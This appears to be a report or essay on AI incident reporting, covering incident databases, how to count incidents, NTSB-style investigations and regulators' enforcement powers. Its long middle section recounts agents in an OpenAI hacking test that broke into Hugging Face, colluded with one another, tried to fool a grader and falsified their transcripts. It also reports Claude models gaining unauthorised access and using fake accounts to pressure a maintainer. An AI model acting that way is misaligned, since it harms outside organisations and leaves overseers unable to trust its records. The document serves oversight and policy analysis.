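All three schemes concentrate on security. McGregor (2026) offered a reason in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a NIST workshop in May. Companies already cooperate against attackers, and a report of an attack presents the company partly as a victim, whereas a report of an accident may lead to a lawsuit against it. McGregor therefore wants governments to begin with security incidents and widen their collection later. This is politically realistic, but it delays the collection of reports on accidents, which have the fewest reporting channels in AI. A scheme limited to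 attacks would have collected none of the 92 cases Kumar and colleagues found in which an agent failed with no attacker involved.

H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would have a broader scope. According to McGregor, it would define terms from "vulnerability" to "catastrophe" and create a path to federal incident reporting that would be voluntary at first.

Employees can also go to the authorities. California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 does not protect outside contractors. A more general California law covers employees who report illegal conduct. Under SB 53, large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send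 monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The Attorney General's first yearly figures on reports from covered employees are due from January 2027. In the EU, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting tool in November 2025, and EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

These channels serve a different purpose from ASRS, because whistleblowers usually accuse an employer, while pilots often report their own mistakes. An engineer who gave an agent too many permissions and caught the error in time has no one to accuse, and the mistake would rarely amount to a catastrophic risk. NASA collects reports of such near misses in aviation, but AI developers have no equivalent place to send them.

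### Three databases built mostly from news

Because companies share so little, the public record of AI incidents comes mainly from journalists. The three best-known collections use different methods.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Responsible AI Collaborative, a US non-profit | OECD, an intergovernmental body | Independent public-interest project |
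| Funding | Donations, grants and sponsors | OECD, with support from a foundation | Small, irregular donations |
| How entries arrive | Anyone can submit; editors also search | Software scans the news every day | Anyone can submit |
| Who decides | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
| What qualifies | Alleged harm or near harm | Incidents and hazards | Incidents and controversies |
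| Size | Entry numbers up to 1828 in November 2026 | About 19,660 in early December 2026 | 905 in May 2024 |

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018. By May 2026 its editors had reviewed 6,173 reports, most of them news articles, and grouped them into far fewer incidents. McGregor (2026) reported in *Funding the AIID* that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that its hosting costs were rising. UL Research Institutes, a safety-science non-profit, has supported the database's research (*DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents*).

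The database is now seeking sponsors among firms that sell AI compliance services. Sponsors get early access to data and "direct input into the development of the database". These firms benefit when clients worry about AI incidents, so they have an interest in a long and alarming list. AI developers would be even more awkward sponsors, since they might want their own entries removed.

The OECD's monitor relies on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how two OpenAI models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the label most of its articles received. Another model writes the summary and checks whether the event is already on the list. The OECD does not independently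 verify the articles and is still developing a way for the public to submit incidents.

This method finds far more events than human editors could, in many more languages, but it also produces some odd entries. In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed speeches by Bill Gates and the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service as hazards because both had warned about AI. It had two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. It also classed an attempted romance scam in Taiwan as an incident, but under the OECD's own definitions it was a hazard, because bank staff and police had stopped the victim from sending any money.

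AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) has the widest scope of the three. Its reviewers also accept disputes in which nobody has shown harm. In May 2024 it held 905 entries and the AI Incident Database held 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The wider scope may account for some of that difference, so the figures do not measure how thoroughly each team searched.

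CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* describes AI incident databases as dependent on irregular donations, volunteers who enter the data, and reports from the public. CSET wants one system to collect compulsory, voluntary and public reports. It cites American health care, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

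### What a rising count means

News outlets often treat the number of entries as a measure of harm. TechRound (2026), for example, wrote that recorded AI harm had "reached a new level" because the AI Incident Database logged 346 cases in 2025, 179 of them deepfakes. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain why such a count is ambiguous. It depends on how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how much of the harm somebody reports:

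entries = uses × harm per use × share of harms that reach the database

An invented example shows how far these can diverge.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Harms per 10,000 uses | 1 | 0.8 |
| Total harms | 100 | 160 |
| Share that reaches the database | 10% | 15% |
| Entries | 10 | 24 |

The number of entries rises by 140% and the number of people harmed rises by 60%, from 100 to 160, but harm per use falls by 20%. A regulator might conclude that the technology was getting much more dangerous if it saw only the entries, or overlook the 60 additional victims if it saw only the harm per use.

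For most AI products, nobody outside the company knows how often people use them. The share of harms that reach a database also changes with press interest. TIME reported that entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and attributed part of the increase to greater media attention. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of AI systems that pursue hidden goals, adds that databases built on news reports favour events that are new, emotional or deadly. The news seldom covers slow or scattered harms, such as a hiring tool's rejection of older applicants.

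Editors' choices also affect the number of entries. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 between May and July 2026. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, explains that he noticed manipulated videos around Kosovo's election and then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search improved the record by adding events that the international press had mostly ignored, but it also made the trend in entries less reliable.

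A single database entry can cover one victim or thousands. Dutch officials wrongly accused many families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and Paeth and colleagues ask whether this was one incident or one for every family. Mengesha and colleagues had the same problem when they used the AI Incident Database to count conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024, with one harm in each, and 12 for 2025. The 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, because a few described whole groups of users. Estimated harms therefore rose at least 5,000-fold while entries rose sixfold, largely because of what a few organisations had chosen to publish.

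Mengesha and colleagues suggest estimating harm and use separately, then comparing their growth rates. If the plausible range for either spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no answer. Comparing trends removes a constant bias, as when the press always covers one harm in ten, but not a change in the bias, such as the rise from 10% to 15% in the example above.

The OECD's monitor offers a simpler correction by comparing incidents with all AI news. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of that news, even though media attention to them seems to have grown. This is a useful check on the raw total, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of AI use. For example, a month of articles about falling technology stocks would lower the percentage even if AI were no safer.

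Aviation has the same difficulty with voluntary reports. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, described a fall in reports to a programme for charter operators. The foundation that provided the figures said that flying might have become safer or that employees might have taken part less. NASA tried to avoid this problem by surveying airline pilots about how often they had experienced particular events. In 2009, GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, judged the survey a successful proof of concept but wanted changes before anyone revived it. A similar survey of businesses that use AI agents could estimate how common failures are, including unreported ones.

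### Estimating the incidents on no list

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many in a second catch are already marked. Researchers can use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the total number of incidents from two lists.

Suppose one database lists 200 incidents from a given year, another lists 150, and 60 appear on both. The first database therefore contains 60 of the second one's 150 incidents, or 40%. If it also contains 40% of all incidents, the total is 200 ÷ 0.4 = 500. In general:

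estimated total = (size of list 1 × size of list 2) ÷ number on both

The two lists together contain 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so about 210 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Databases built from news break this assumption, because a famous event will probably appear on both. Suppose 50 of the 60 shared incidents were so famous that no editor could have missed them. The lists then contain 150 and 100 less famous incidents, with only 10 in common. The estimated total for these is 150 × 100 ÷ 10 = 1,500. Adding the 50 famous ones gives 1,550, of which 1,260 are on neither list. The first calculation gave only 210 missing incidents because the famous events made both lists look far more complete than they were.

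Poor matching causes the opposite error. If researchers failed to recognise 20 of the 60 shared incidents, perhaps because their titles differed between the databases, the estimate would rise from 500 to 750. The researchers would also have to apply one definition to both lists before comparing them, or the speeches and near misses in the OECD's list would distort the result. No version of the method can count events that had no chance of reaching the press, such as a failure that only a developer's engineers saw, so someone inside the company has to report those.

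### What people have done with the records

Researchers have found these databases useful. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) used the AI Incident Database to study who takes responsibility after AI does harm, and found that an identifiable culprit did not necessarily lead to more accountability. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted its monitor's entries into 14 themes and tracked which were gaining or losing press coverage. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrowed methods that health officials use to follow diseases, including nowcasting, which estimates how many recent cases have not yet been recorded. McGregor, who worked on the project, told the NIST workshop that nowcasting AI incidents was possible but very hard.

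Public bodies have mostly used the records to write definitions and standards. The OECD built its common reporting framework partly on the AI Incident Database's work, and McGregor says the framework led two standards organisations, ETSI and ISO, to start work on incident standards. He also lists central banks among the database's users.

Examples of developers changing a product because of an entry are much harder to find. In his review of the database's first eight years, McGregor writes that it has helped thousands of researchers, educators and engineers build better and safer systems, but he does not name a system or a change. Some engineers may have learned from the entries without saying so. Companies also have legal reasons not to disclose that they knew about a danger from someone else's accident.

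Replit changed its product after its agent deleted a live database, but it was responding to Jason Lemkin's public posts, which had already embarrassed the company. The AI Incident Database entry recorded the incident for other developers, who could have made the same change before losing a customer's data. If this had been an aviation incident, NASA would have sent them an alert and asked what they planned to do. The AI Incident Database has accepted companies' responses since 2022, so its editors could start by sending each new entry to the developers of similar products and publishing the replies.

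## Independent investigation of serious incidents

A database entry or a first report to a regulator contains what somebody knew and was willing to write down soon after an incident. Finding out why the incident happened takes longer, and the people who understand the system best often work for the company at fault.

An investigator with the power to preserve evidence needs to use that power on the first day, because some evidence disappears within hours. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the most recent two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the accident.

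An investigator can also look into why a model behaved as it did, which a short incident report might not show. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a developer that catches its model deleting the code that monitors it. If the model was merely confused, perhaps while trying to make a program run faster, a filter that holds destructive commands for a person's approval should be enough. If the model was deliberately subverting the monitoring, it would get around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protections.

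Companies can also be slow to correct their own accounts. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how Chinese hackers had obtained a key that let them read American officials' email. In November it told the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel, that the explanation was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

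### The National Transportation Safety Board

The usual model for such investigations is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It began work in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully separate in 1975 because the department's regulators might share responsibility for an accident. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

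NTSB investigators can enter an accident site without an invitation, take and test wreckage, inspect records and subpoena witnesses. But they rely on companies for expertise, since the firm that built an aircraft knows it best. The board therefore lets manufacturers, airlines and unions join an investigation as "parties". The parties supply engineers, but may not send lawyers or insurers. They help to gather facts and can submit their own view of the cause, but the board's staff write the analysis.

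Parties to a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation may not release information about it without the board's approval. In 2018 the NTSB removed Tesla as a party to its investigation of a fatal crash because the company had published details of the evidence. The board could still demand Tesla's records.

The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of an accident and leaves liability to the courts. Federal law bars the board's report from evidence in lawsuits for damages, although lawyers can use its investigators' factual findings. This gives companies less reason to fear the board's analysis without depriving victims of the facts.

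In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated more than the conduct of the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone. It also found that the software did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, that Uber supervised its drivers poorly, and that the company had no adequate system for managing safety. Prosecutors separately charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

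The NTSB cannot order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Department of Transportation has to reply within 90 days and give reasons if it refuses, and the board publishes a rating of each response. Companies do not have to reply. In 2017 the board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. By February 2020, all of them except Tesla had replied.

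### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. During the test, about 1,200 agents communicated with one another without permission, and about 700 took part in the attack.

OpenAI agreed on 29 July to let outsiders investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out the terms of the investigation in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

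OpenAI limited the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the last week of that period. The investigators had seven questions to answer:

- which models took part;
- what instructions the agents had;
- what they did, and in what order;
- how their written reasoning developed;
- whether they tried to conceal their actions;
- how they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed to the behaviour.

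OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's investigation and repairs.

METR took no fee, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models, mostly to analyse the data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could always describe the general scope and terms. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted in the text. Their private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 of these quotations and had them paraphrase others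 to protect its intellectual property.

The original plan was for a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and received about 200 more during the first visit. On their second visit they worked out that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, and OpenAI later put the share at about 30%. For the third visit OpenAI supplied a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

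To check whether any agents were missing from their transcripts, the investigators had an AI system search the transcripts for the agent behind each of 100 randomly chosen messages. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely source for six more, leaving one unmatched. If missing agents had written 4.7% of all messages, a sample of 100 would contain at most one of those messages only about 5% of the time. The sample therefore supports the investigators' view that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, provided the AI system matched them correctly.

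The extra visits changed the findings as well as the amount of evidence. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of the agents' project, was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. A two-day inquiry would have missed the falsification, a serious omission, and misunderstood who was in charge.

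### Comparing the two reports

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day the investigators published their 91-page report. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to check it. The two reports agree on the basic events but differ in coverage and, on two points, in substance.

| Subject | METR and Redwood | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Mainly 7–13 July | April to July |
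| Models | About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | Same two models, with the research model mainly responsible |
| Main aim of the attack | To learn how the test's scoring worked | To find solutions to the test |
| Falsified records | In at least 96 transcripts | No observed attempt affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately saw |
| Origins in training | Excluded | Cheating and probing of systems increased during training |
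| Missed warnings | Excluded | Several, from late May onwards |
| Repairs | Excluded | New isolation, monitoring, training and incident procedures |

OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, the agents could already produce the required answers within hours of making contact with one another. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool the scoring system, which they expected to reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check.

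The difference matters for prevention because hiding a test's answers more carefully would help against agents that want to steal them, but not against agents that already have them and want to deceive the grader. OpenAI also acknowledges that the agents tried to trick the grader, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. The outside account is more convincing on motive because it traces the attack through particular messages and decisions.

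The disagreement over falsified records is harder to resolve. OpenAI may have been referring to different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. If it meant the same ones, its statement conflicts with the 96 altered transcripts. The investigators found only small, obvious test alterations and saw no sign that agents had made them to fool people, but subtler alterations would have been harder to find. Investigators of AI agents therefore need records that the agents cannot alter, like the flight recorders used in aircraft investigations.

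OpenAI's report is more informative about the company's own mistakes. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff linked it to agents communicating through a shared internal system. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Responders took the system offline on 5 July after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

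OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these facts, but outsiders have to rely on its account. An investigator with the NTSB's powers would have asked who decided to resume testing, what they knew about the first compromise, and whether anyone objected. The METR and Redwood team interviewed nine researchers but had no authority to pursue those questions.

The team also did not check OpenAI's claims about prevention. OpenAI writes that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. It also reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise systems during this test. Both claims may be true, but a company testing its own repairs has an interest in the result. OpenAI consulted the security firm CrowdStrike, which worked with its lawyers, but did not publish a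 CrowdStrike report alongside its own.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report did not include the exact instructions it had given the agents, though the investigators described their substance. The agents were told to use one specified weakness in each target and were warned that they would fail if they used another method. Many of the tasks had no such solution. OpenAI found that no model in its tests had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

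### When AI reads the evidence

Three people could not have read 1,300 transcripts in six days, because many were millions of tokens long (tokens are the pieces of text a model processes). They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search the records, classify events and write summaries.

Wijk and colleagues describe several problems with this arrangement. Their AI assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check, and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had written an innocent-looking description of a harmful change to Hugging Face's code. The first assistant to review the case did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have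 overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

The most serious possibility is that Sol misled the investigators on purpose. They found no instance of this but were not confident that they would have noticed one. The first search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, which the investigators found only through follow-up work and a more specific search. A badly worded question could have caused them to be missed, so the failure doesn't show that Sol was protecting other agents.

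Even so, the analysis produced evidence that people could check. The investigators read selected passages and many of the messages themselves, so their finding that hundreds of agents cooperated does not depend on one summary. Negative findings are weaker. Sol found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered warning a human and none in which one did, but the second result depends on Sol having recognised every warning.

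In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a group of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering files for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. METR's request was useful even before METR had analysed anything, because it led Anthropic to check its records again.

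Anthropic then ran a simple filter over about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Claude did not review the other 472 million or so. If people read a random 3,000 of these and found nothing, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 0.1% on the share containing serious incidents, or about 472,000 transcripts. Random checks can therefore reveal that a filter fails often, but they cannot rule out a few serious misses.

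Future investigators could use a model from a different developer alongside the one under investigation and compare the results. They could also plant transcripts with known misconduct in the data. If the AI found 45 of 50 planted cases, they could estimate that it catches roughly 90% of that kind of misconduct. The estimate would not cover kinds of misconduct nobody thought to plant, and two models trained in similar ways might share a blind spot. People would still have to read the passages behind the most important findings.

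### Was a restricted inquiry worth accepting?

Critics of the inquiry praised the investigators' work but objected to OpenAI's terms. They argued that three people were too few, and that OpenAI had excluded the questions whose answers might embarrass it most. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test how it behaved in slightly different conditions. Some critics also thought the report should not be called independent, because OpenAI had the right to redact it and was free not to invite METR again.

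In its defence, METR argues that voluntary access needs encouragement. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that they knew a harsh approach might deter developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This concern affected some of their choices when drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions and think OpenAI set a strong precedent by giving open access to its staff and data.

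The record supports part of this defence. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and gave them data that strengthened their findings and made them less comfortable for the company. Their report contradicts OpenAI's account of the agents' main aim and reveals falsified records. An inquiry under OpenAI's editorial control would probably not have published both findings. By August, Anthropic was preparing to share its own transcripts with METR, but it had begun before the OpenAI report appeared, so that report cannot have prompted the decision.

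Access to Anthropic may also be improving. Jurkovic and colleagues noted in October that they had agreed to their limited review of Anthropic's risk report before the company announced broader access for independent evaluators. They expected different terms in the future.

But precedent is also a reason why voluntary inquiries are not enough. If investigators soften their wording to keep developers willing to cooperate, readers cannot tell which sentences they softened. The hope of future access then influences investigators much as the hope of future fees influences auditors. Other developers may also learn from the precedent that they can exclude management decisions and still call the result an independent assessment.

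The critics are right about the scope, but METR was justified in accepting the terms. It disclosed them clearly and obtained findings that OpenAI had not published, and refusing would have left the public with only OpenAI's report. The inquiry provides good evidence about what the agents did during one week, but almost no independent evidence about whether OpenAI managed the risk competently.

The lack of access to the research model is harder to judge. OpenAI had shut it down and locked away its weights, which was a sensible way to contain a model that had just taken part in an attack, but this also prevented anyone outside the company from testing competing explanations. OpenAI could have let the investigators run the model on an isolated computer, with both sides watching. The danger of running it was a reason for strict conditions, but OpenAI had told the investigators that even its own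 researchers could not use it.

### METR's plan for routine investigations

Before the inquiry began, METR had called for a much fuller process. The Decoder reported that METR wants developers to log incidents in which agents clearly act against people's intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely.

Investigators would first establish what the agent did, which safeguards were active, and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in training, asking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

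Investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and permission to search training data for similar events. For the deepest investigations, METR suggests experiments in which the developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and a narrower one to provide basic facts sooner.

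OpenAI's own findings show why an investigation should cover training. In one case, a model had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and was rewarded, which made similar conduct more likely. OpenAI reports that this kind of cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. An outsider with access to the training records could test whether rewards for cheating explain the July attack or are merely consistent with it.

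METR's plan could start without a new law if developers agreed to the terms before an incident occurred. After an incident, a company negotiating the terms would already know which questions it wanted to avoid. The agreement could specify which events trigger an investigation, how long the company must keep evidence, and what it may redact. A developer could still break the agreement, but that would be more noticeable than never inviting investigators at all.

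### A public investigation board

Some critics of the OpenAI inquiry want a law requiring outside investigation once an incident reaches a certain severity. A public board with powers like the NTSB's could conduct these investigations. The table compares what the board would need with what METR's investigators would need under a prior agreement.

| Task | Investigation by prior agreement | Public board |
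|---|---|---|
| Start an inquiry | A list of qualifying incidents | Legal power to choose cases, and prompt notice of them |
| Preserve evidence | A promise to keep logs, models and training records | Orders that carry penalties |
| Question people | Access to staff, with protection from retaliation | Power to subpoena staff and managers |
| Reproduce the behaviour | Supervised use of the models involved | Power to require the same, even for a model the developer has locked away |
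| Publish | Redaction of real secrets, with a neutral person to settle disputes | Final control over the report, after hearing the company's objections |
| Follow up | A public reply to every recommendation | A legal deadline for replies and a public record of progress |

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which revealed that Microsoft had left a mistaken explanation uncorrected, shows why an AI incident board should be established by statute. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, using the NTSB as a model. It could not subpoena evidence, and some of its members came from technology companies. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telecommunications networks. An AI board would need members with fixed terms and a budget that officials could not withdraw during an awkward investigation.

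Congress can also investigate. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee examining attacks by AI agents. He said policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed in AI systems (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A congressional committee can subpoena a developer, which METR cannot do. But it would struggle to analyse thousands of long transcripts without specialists, and much of what METR could tell it came from material developers had chosen to share.

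A board would also have to be independent of evaluators. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, where a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. In July, models took unsanctioned actions against real people during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) investigated its own incident, and Anthropic separately analysed its model's behaviour. Both organisations had relevant knowledge, but each had a reason to emphasise the other's failure.

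An AI incident board would benefit from the NTSB's party system, under which the developer, the evaluator and the victim could all supply experts without controlling the conclusion. Rival developers would be less suitable as parties than rival airlines, because they could learn valuable training methods from the evidence. The board would therefore need its own engineers and secure computers, and enough money to buy AI analysis from more than one company. At the rate the OpenAI inquiry used credits, ten investigations of similar size would cost about $4 million in computing, excluding staff.

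## What follows from a bad finding or a reported incident

METR and Redwood Research could report that OpenAI's agents had falsified records, but they could not make OpenAI act on it. A finding changes a developer's conduct only if it reaches someone who can hold back a release, impose a fine, award damages, refuse insurance or take business elsewhere. Some of these people gained new powers in 2025 and 2026, but there are few known cases of them using these powers against a frontier developer over safety.

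### The developer's board

Directors can act fastest, because they need no new law and can see evidence that isn't public. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can halt the release of a model. In October 2025 the company confirmed this power in agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were reviewing its restructuring. Soon afterwards the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever halted or changed a release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee is strict or lenient, or whether it has ever faced a hard case.

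Directors also depend on staff and investors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days, after most employees threatened to leave. The dispute concerned his candour with the board, not a test result, but a director who wants to stop a profitable release could expect similar opposition. The board committees that six companies promised in the White House accord may come under the same pressure.

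### Powers that regulators already have

The European Commission has the broadest enforcement powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to take these steps under the AI Act:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give them access.
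3. It can require the developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or giving misleading answers, even if its model complied with the rules. The AI Office can demand access that METR has to negotiate for.

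The Commission may soon use these powers against a frontier developer. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped tests and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that proceedings could open in December or slip to January. The Commission had sent both companies questions in October, partly to learn whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that officials had "only sent requests for information" and were assessing the replies, although Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the requests as an investigation.

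Both companies' incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. The companies may also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for events before August. Neither problem applies to their replies to the October questions. If those questions were formal requests under the Act, a misleading answer would itself be grounds for a fine.

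American states have weaker powers. California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from large developers that fail to report an incident, make false statements about catastrophic risk or break their own published safety frameworks. An outside evaluator could therefore supply evidence for a penalty by showing that a developer had skipped a test it had promised. But penalizing broken commitments also encourages developers to make vague ones, which are harder to break.

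SB 53 does not authorise anyone to order a model's withdrawal. Officials have sometimes used laws written for other purposes to do this, as when the federal government used export controls to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days.

Privacy and consumer regulators acted earlier. In March 2023, shortly after a leak of ChatGPT users' data, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks and restored it after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. That December, the US Federal Trade Commission banned Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Both regulators could use long-standing laws to stop a company from using data or technology it wanted to keep using.

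### What California has proposed

California officials decided that the July breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but the breach still influenced state policy. On 18 September Governor Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend stronger rules. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as a response to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents and to public alarm. The order revived the idea of a "kill switch", which had been part of a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024.

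The agencies' report came out on 18 November. The Governor of California presented it as a set of recommendations, none of which is yet law:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.
- They would report more kinds of safety incident.
- They would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
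- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Mandatory testing would fill the largest gap in SB 813, which lets companies decide whether to hire an auditor. The shutdown power is useful only if officials learn of a danger in time. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until a week after the attack had ended, so a state order would have come too late. A containment plan tested beforehand would have had a better chance of stopping the attack.

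A cap on self-improvement would be harder to enforce because officials would have to measure how much of the work AI was doing and how much it sped up progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and their best estimate of the pace of progress there was still a wide range.

At least one developer has called for similar federal powers. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said qualified outsiders should test powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes his view that the authorities should block or reverse the release of models that fail. A blocked release could cost a company that depends on new models for revenue far more than any fine under state law.

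### What an audit is worth in court

People harmed by AI can sue even if no regulator acts. Under the final text of SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces, an audit to a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can point to its audit, but a jury can still find the developer careless. Failing to meet one of these standards does not by itself make the developer liable.

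Earlier versions of the bill offered much more protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analyses the March 2025 version, under which certification by a state-approved private body would have been a defence against any claim for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have won damages from the company or the developer.

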